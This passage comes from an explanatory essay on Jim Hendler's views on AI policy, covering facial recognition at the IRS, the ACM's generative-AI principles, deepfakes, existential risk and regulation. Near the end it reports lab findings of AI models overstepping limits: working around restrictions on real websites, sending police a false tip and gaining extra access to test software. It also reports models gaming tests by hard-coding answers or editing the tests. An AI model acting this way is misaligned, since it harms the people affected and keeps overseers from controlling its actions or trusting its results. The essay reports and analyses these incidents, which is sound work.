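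He also rejected the idea that AI could do the job without such a framework, because computers are "very bad at 'I'll know it when I see it'". The same objection applied to ICE's plan, where nobody had defined a contributing member of society. His comparison with libel is imperfect, because a libel case usually has an identifiable victim and a specific false statement about that person, whereas a false claim about an election may harm millions of people slightly and nobody in particular. The First Amendment also protects much false speech. Hendler pointed out that a definition was missing but did not propose one.

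### The IRS and ID.me

In early 2022 Hendler returned to facial recognition in an essay for The Conversation about the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. *Slate* and *Scientific American* reprinted it. Scientific American's version, *Facial Recognition Plan from IRS Raises Big Concerns*, opens with the incorrect statement that people would need an account with a private company, ID.me, to file taxes online. The IRS planned to require ID.me for tasks such as viewing a tax account or getting a transcript online, and it told Axios that people could file and pay without a selfie (*IRS face recognition program raises hackles*).

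ID.me compared a selfie from each person who signed up with the photo on their identity document, to stop criminals from claiming other people's refunds. Anyone who failed the check could make a video call to a "trusted referee". ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, said about 10% of people needed the call.

Hendler's first objection concerned accuracy. He cited federal tests which found that American face-matching algorithms generally produced more false positives for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, although he added that recent results were better. He also asked readers to imagine a disfiguring accident that locked them out of their medical insurer's website. The test results concern false positives, which let an impostor in when a system compares one face with one document. The accident example describes a false negative, in which the system fails to recognise the account's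 owner and keeps them out.

Hendler also did not distinguish the one-to-one matching in the IRS plan from a search for one face among many. In *The IRS Should Stop Using Facial Recognition*, an article he quoted on another point, Buolamwini accused ID.me of blurring the two. The base-rate problem is much worse in a search, because a system comparing a photo with millions of others has millions of chances to make a false match. In a one-to-one check, most people who claim to be a particular taxpayer are telling the truth. The evidence that led the ACM committee to ask for a suspension therefore applies only partly to the IRS plan.

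His other objections did not depend on how accurate the matching was. ID.me collected a great deal of personal information under a privacy policy that he found long and hard to read, and it shared some data on internet use with partners. He asked who checked the company's security, since a breach could expose the tax information of millions of people. He also warned that agencies could use private firms "to get around regulations" that limit government power. Americans on the left and right have long opposed a compulsory national identity card, but he suggested that the government could get much the same thing without passing a law if agencies all required an account with the same company.

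This last argument is the best in the essay because it concerns who holds the data and which rules bind them, so better software would not answer it. The question about auditing also soon looked justified. ID.me had publicly denied using one-to-many searches on applicants for unemployment benefits. But ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank that defended the IRS, noted a CyberScoop report that the company had been using them all along.

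Within days, on 7 February 2022, the IRS announced that it would move away from third-party facial recognition (IRS, 2022). Two weeks later, it offered taxpayers a live video interview that required no biometric data (IRS, 2022). They could still choose ID.me's face check, with new requirements for deleting their images. The agency also promised to introduce Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service. Hendler's essay was one of many objections to the original plan, which senators of both parties had also opposed.

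Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, thought the retreat was a mistake. In a *Washington Post* op-ed that he excerpted on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he called the accusations about bias and privacy false and the harm from the "panicky retreat" enormous. He had a fair case on bias. ITIF's *IRS Was Wrong to Give In to Hysteria* (2022) pointed out that the best algorithms in federal tests were highly accurate across most groups, and that the accuracy of the one ID.me used varied little between them. Baker was also right that refusing a security measure has drawbacks. Hendler mentioned identity theft but did not weigh it against the risks he described. Still, the algorithms' accuracy does not settle who should hold the data. The IRS's compromise dealt with both men's concerns fairly well, because it let people choose between the face check and an alternative.

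Hendler wrote that the country stood at "the edge of a slippery slope" and asked government to put "a lot more care and due diligence" into the question before it went further, rather than impose a ban. In 2019 he had relied on an informed public, and in 2021 he had asked for legal definitions of harm and responsibility. Due diligence puts the duty on the agency that buys the technology, which is the right place to catch a bad contract before people depend on it. But it is weaker than what he had asked for in 2020 and 2021, because without a law the agency decides for itself whether it has been careful enough.

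Events since then show the weakness. In August 2026 the White House's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) made Login.gov the standard way to sign in to federal services. Agencies have two years to offer it, but according to Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026) they may keep commercial providers too. Kimery (2026), in *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*, reports that the government is also expanding Login.gov's biometric defences, partly against deepfakes, so moving from ID.me to Login.gov would not necessarily end the use of biometrics. The government also still uses ID.me. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*, reports that the IRS now accepts either service and in January gave ID.me a contract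 worth more than $1 billion without competition. In October the Treasury began requiring ID.me to buy or redeem savings bonds online.

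## Generative AI and the case for regulation, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, eight months after the IRS gave up its plan, the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for automated systems that Malatino (2023) lists in *Rensselaer Expert Weighs in on White House's Blueprint*. Developers should test systems before release, monitor them afterwards, and design them not to discriminate. Organisations should protect personal data and use it only in the context in which they collected it. People should know when an automated system is in use and how it may affect them, and should be able to opt out and reach a human.

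Hendler, who had raised some of the same issues about the IRS, welcomed the Blueprint. In a statement as chair of the ACM's Technology Policy Council, he called it "exciting" that the United States was joining an international movement to "understand and control the impact of new computing technologies". But the Blueprint's five principles had no legal force, so they did not provide the legal definitions of harm and responsibility on social media that he had asked for in 2021.

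### The ACM's principles for generative AI

A few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public debate turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. On 27 June 2023 the ACM issued eight principles for developing and using it. Hendler chaired the ACM's Technology Policy Council at the time, but the society's US and European technology policy committees wrote the principles, so they are not a statement of his own.

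Four of the principles were new. According to *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, a provider should assess a system's risks and rank them on a scale from minimal to unacceptable. It should let people keep their personal data out of training, and it should have a way to track and correct the model's errors. The principle on ownership was mainly a request that legislators update intellectual property law to protect human creators without restricting access to data too much.

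The committees adapted the other four from an ACM statement of October 2022, according to *GenAI*, a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI). A company should disclose that it is using generative AI, especially where the system imitates a person. It should keep records of its models, algorithms, data and outputs so that others can audit them, and reduce the environmental impact where it can. It should also guard against malware in AI-written code and against "poisoned" training data, which an attacker has planted to make the model misbehave. The committees also reaffirmed five older principles: legitimacy, minimising harm, interpretability, maintainability and accountability.

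Some of this is routine engineering, such as keeping records. Correcting errors is much harder, because a language model does not store each fact in one place where an engineer can look it up and change it. An opt-out also does little for someone whose data a company has already used, unless the company retrains the model. Like the Blueprint, the principles were not binding.

In their introduction, the committees warned that generative AI could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice". Hendler sounded much less alarmed when he spoke for himself a few months later. The two positions are compatible, since a catastrophe need not destroy humanity, but they differ in emphasis.

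### The limits of AI coding

Hendler had already written about one kind of generative AI under his own name, in a letter to *Science* titled *Understanding the limits of AI coding* (Hendler, 2023). AlphaCode, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could solve the kind of short, self-contained problems set in programming competitions. Hendler argued that producing code is only part of a programmer's work. Human developers also choose meaningful variable names and add comments so that others can maintain their code. Understanding and extending someone else's code may be harder than writing it. Code for critical uses, such as airline flight systems, also goes through extensive testing. He wrote that AI models had "yet to address" any of this, and he wanted people to evaluate their limits before putting them to real use.

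This was correct in February 2023, and parts of it stayed correct for some time. In MIT's *Can AI really code?*, the computer scientist Alex Gu complained that AI systems often gave him a large, unstructured file with only superficial tests. But AI has become much better at working with other people's code. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced a test called *SWE-bench* in October 2023. It gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and checks its fixes against the projects' own tests. The best model at the time fixed about 2% of the bugs. By late 2025, several models fixed more than 70% of the bugs in a version that programmers had screened for fairness.

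His demand for evaluation has held up better than his list of limits. Tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to check, so a program can pass them and still do the wrong thing.

### The 2024 interview

Hendler discussed AI's risks more fully in an interview that RPI published in early 2024. He said the Skynet scenario from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer turns on humanity, was not likely, and he considered the possibility that AI is an existential threat "near zero". He said the biggest risks at the time came from "unregulated uses".

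Earlier in the interview, Hendler also raised the dangers of facial recognition. He thought some people deploying other kinds of AI had used the noise about language models to avoid publicity. He considered unlocking a phone with one's face harmless, but said police use of the technology had led to the arrest of innocent people. He added that lighting could cause false matches and that error rates were higher for minorities.

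Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, was one of those people. In 2020 Detroit police arrested him on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had matched a blurry image from a shop's camera to his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor who had only seen the video had then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams was in that set because the software had found that he resembled the man in the video, so the contractor's choice added almost no independent evidence, even though it looked like human oversight. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

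He was less worried about military AI than he had been in the Emerj interview. He now said that legitimate governments were generally being careful, although non-state groups were abusing some of the technology. In his view, the systems either did not outperform traditional weapons or still needed people to deploy them. He said international limits "would be nice", but that most scientists did not see this as the biggest risk. This is a reasonable account of the technology in early 2024, but it leaves out his earlier worry about using computers where human judgment is needed. That worry still applies to weapons that do not outperform older ones, because they can also attack the wrong target.

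Hendler expected necessity, with some regulation, to reduce the environmental impact of AI's energy use. High electricity bills give companies a reason to make each computation cheaper. But cheaper computation encourages people to use more of it, and in 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity consumption would more than double by 2030.

### Deepfakes and the Pentagon picture

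Hendler spent most of his answer about risk on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or sound made with AI. He said they were getting easier and cheaper to make, and most were legal. He recalled a video of the Pentagon being bombed, which had caused a drop in the stock market and panic in parts of Washington before people realised it was fake. Some people still believed the bombing had happened, he said, because they had seen it. "The worst part is that the video didn't violate any laws," he added, arguing that regulation "must catch up with use."

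News reports from 22 May 2023 describe a still image, not a video, of smoke rising beside a building that was supposed to be the Pentagon. Verified Twitter accounts spread it, share prices dipped for a few minutes, and the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The correction slightly strengthens Hendler's case, because a still image took less skill to fake than a video. His legal claim is less certain. Federal law already punishes some hoaxes about attacks, as well as false news spread to manipulate share prices, so whether the image was illegal would depend on who made it and why.

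Lawmakers have since passed several laws on deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. New York prosecutors can treat explicit deepfakes like real intimate pictures shared without consent, according to amNewYork's *The legal reality of fake images*. The state also banned AI deepfakes of minors in 2025, as WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reports. The New York State Bar Association (NYSBA) counts New York among more than a dozen states with laws on deepfakes in elections.

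New York has also regulated commercial uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) describes a law, due to take effect in June 2026, that requires advertisers to disclose any "synthetic performer". The term means an AI-made figure that passes for a human performer but is not recognisable as any particular real person. A federal bill, the No FAKES Act, would prohibit deepfakes that use someone's voice or likeness without permission. Its supporters reintroduced it in 2025 after an earlier version stalled, according to Golenbock.

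None of these measures would cover the Pentagon picture Hendler chose as his example, which was not sexual, did not imitate anyone, advertised nothing and had no connection with an election. Legislators have mostly dealt with fakes that have an identifiable victim, which are also the easiest to regulate under the First Amendment. When California passed a broader law against deceptive election deepfakes in 2024, a federal judge blocked most of it within weeks on free-speech grounds. Enforcement is also difficult because, according to the ACM's AI group, no existing detector is reliable enough to prove by itself that something is AI-generated.

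### Hinton's opposing view

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, agrees with Hendler about fakes but not about extinction. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he proposed treating fakes like counterfeit money, with ten years in prison for anyone who makes an AI video without labeling it. But his main worry was that AI would become more intelligent than people and take control.

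Hinton had changed his mind after about fifty years of assuming that computers would improve by becoming more like brains. He noted that a system like ChatGPT has about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet stores thousands of times more general facts than any person knows. This suggested to him that it had a better way of learning. Thousands of copies of one digital model can also train on different material and combine what they learn by copying their connection strengths, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences.

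The comparison with the brain is open to doubt. These models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that amount. Knowing many facts also differs from being able to carry out a long plan against opposition. The argument about copying is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how computers work and would apply to any future system that runs on them.

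Hinton said that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue", which answers the argument about consciousness that Hendler had used against Stephen Hawking. He compared predicting the future to looking into fog, with a wall at about five years. He thought it foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic, although in December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years.

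If Hinton is right about the fog, neither his own percentage nor Hendler's "near zero" is worth much. Hendler's estimate is also hard to evaluate because he gave no number and no time period. Many people would call one chance in a thousand near zero, but with eight billion people alive, that comes to an average of eight million deaths. That risk would justify a serious effort at prevention, while one chance in a billion would not.

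### What the laboratories have reported

Hinton thought that governments had to deal with fakes, but that keeping control of superintelligence would fall mainly to the researchers building it, who could run small experiments and see what went wrong. By 2026 the laboratories were publishing results of this kind. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. *Fortune* described a case from July in which a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

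Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) reports similar behavior. After several failed attempts at a coding task, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected, or changed the tests to match its code. In September 2026, *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) reported one researcher's ideas for preventing more "rogue AI incidents". The researcher thought cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers needed to close a wide gap between them.

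The incidents in the two system cards show that a system can get around obstacles to finish a task, and that it needs neither malice nor consciousness to do so. This was an assumption in the argument Hendler had to answer in 2015, and companies have now observed it on a small scale. The incidents do not show that AI will destroy humanity. Both companies found the behaviour while testing their models, and nothing in either account suggests that a model could have resisted being shut down. OpenAI called what o1 did benign, but saw elements of power seeking in it because the model had gained extra access to reach its goal.

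The incidents also don't fit his 2024 account, in which the danger came from unregulated uses of AI, meaning what people do with it. Nobody told o1 to use the software that managed its own test, so a law against harmful uses would not cover that case, though a law about how companies test and contain their models might.

Hendler's scepticism is still common among academics. In September 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a global slowdown, computer scientists in ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026) considered fears of an imminent threat largely exaggerated. Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic* (2026) also called for more transparency. A Carnegie Mellon professor in CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026) accepted the risk but thought the dire warnings were misplaced.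 These views only partly support Hendler's estimate, because someone can reject an imminent threat and still think the long-term risk is well above zero.

### How his forecasts have done

In the same interview, Hendler predicted that AI's main impact would come from specialisation. He said that general language models made major mistakes, while models trained on a particular field were starting to show real ability. He expected these specialised models to make legal assistants and nurse practitioners more productive, which would give people access to services they could not otherwise afford.

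So far, general models have had the larger effect. GPT-4, which outscored physicians on difficult cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues, was a general model, and so are the systems that now write much of the world's new software. Specialised systems have also had important successes, including the mammogram reader in the Swedish screening trial. Many professional products combine a general model with a field's documents, and Hendler could fairly count some of these as specialisation. But general models turned out to be much better at specialist work than he expected. On access, the British experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that a capable model does not automatically help a patient who consults it alone, but Hendler's forecast was about professionals using AI, which that experiment did not test.

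Hendler was more successful on creative work. He called AI-written scripts and stories "pretty awful" but thought people were more productive when they supplied the creativity and AI helped with the writing. A few months later he discussed an example on the radio. According to WAMC's *RPI using AI technology to bring Emily Warren Roebling to bicentennial commencement* (2024), researchers at RPI had AI analyse the writings of Roebling, who took over managing the Brooklyn Bridge project when her husband fell ill. The AI then produced dialogue in her style, which an actress voiced.

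An experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gives qualified support to Hendler's view. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most, but these stories were also more similar to one another. In the experiment, the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, which is the reverse of the arrangement Hendler described.

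His remaining forecast, which he called "easy", was that regulation would progress. He mentioned discussions at the United Nations and a ten-year New York programme to promote AI research, which came with guidelines for proper use. The programme, Empire AI, received further state money in 2025. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law with risk levels much like those in the ACM's principles, came into force in August 2024.

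New York went beyond guidelines in 2025, when it became the second state, after California, to pass a law on the most advanced AI models, according to MultiState's *AI policy overview New York*. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. After amendments in early 2026, it is due to take effect in January 2027. The law is mainly meant to prevent catastrophic harm, so Hendler's prediction came true partly because legislators took seriously a kind of danger he had played down. New York also requires companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, to respond appropriately when users express thoughts of self-harm.

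Federal policy moved in the other direction. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and that December he issued an order directing the Attorney General to challenge state laws that appear to impede AI development. *New York’s New AI Guardrails on AI Generated Performers* (Bond, Schoeneck & King, 2026) notes doubts that the order is enforceable. In October 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Regulation has progressed since 2024, mostly in Europe and in individual states, but the forecast of "progress" was so vague that it was unlikely to be wrong.

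### His appearances in 2025 and 2026

Hendler has continued to discuss AI on WAMC, answering listeners' questions in a series of call-in programmes that the station presents as classes. These include *Artificial intelligence 3/2/23* (2023), *Artificial Intelligence 8/7/24* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence with Jim Hendler 2/24/26* (2026). By February 2026, he was a former chair of the ACM's Technology Policy Council. He also joined the station's news panel in September 2025 and again on 28 April 2026, according to WAMC's *4/28/26 Panel* (2026).

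The station's written announcements of these programmes give his biography and the names of the other guests, but none of his opinions. RPI also lists an article called "AI as Force Multiplier" in its news about him. The phrase would fit his long-standing preference for pairing people with machines, but the title alone doesn't show what he argued. It is unclear what he thinks of the RAISE Act or whether he has changed his estimate of existential risk. The 2024 interview remains the best guide to his views, though it is nearly three years old.
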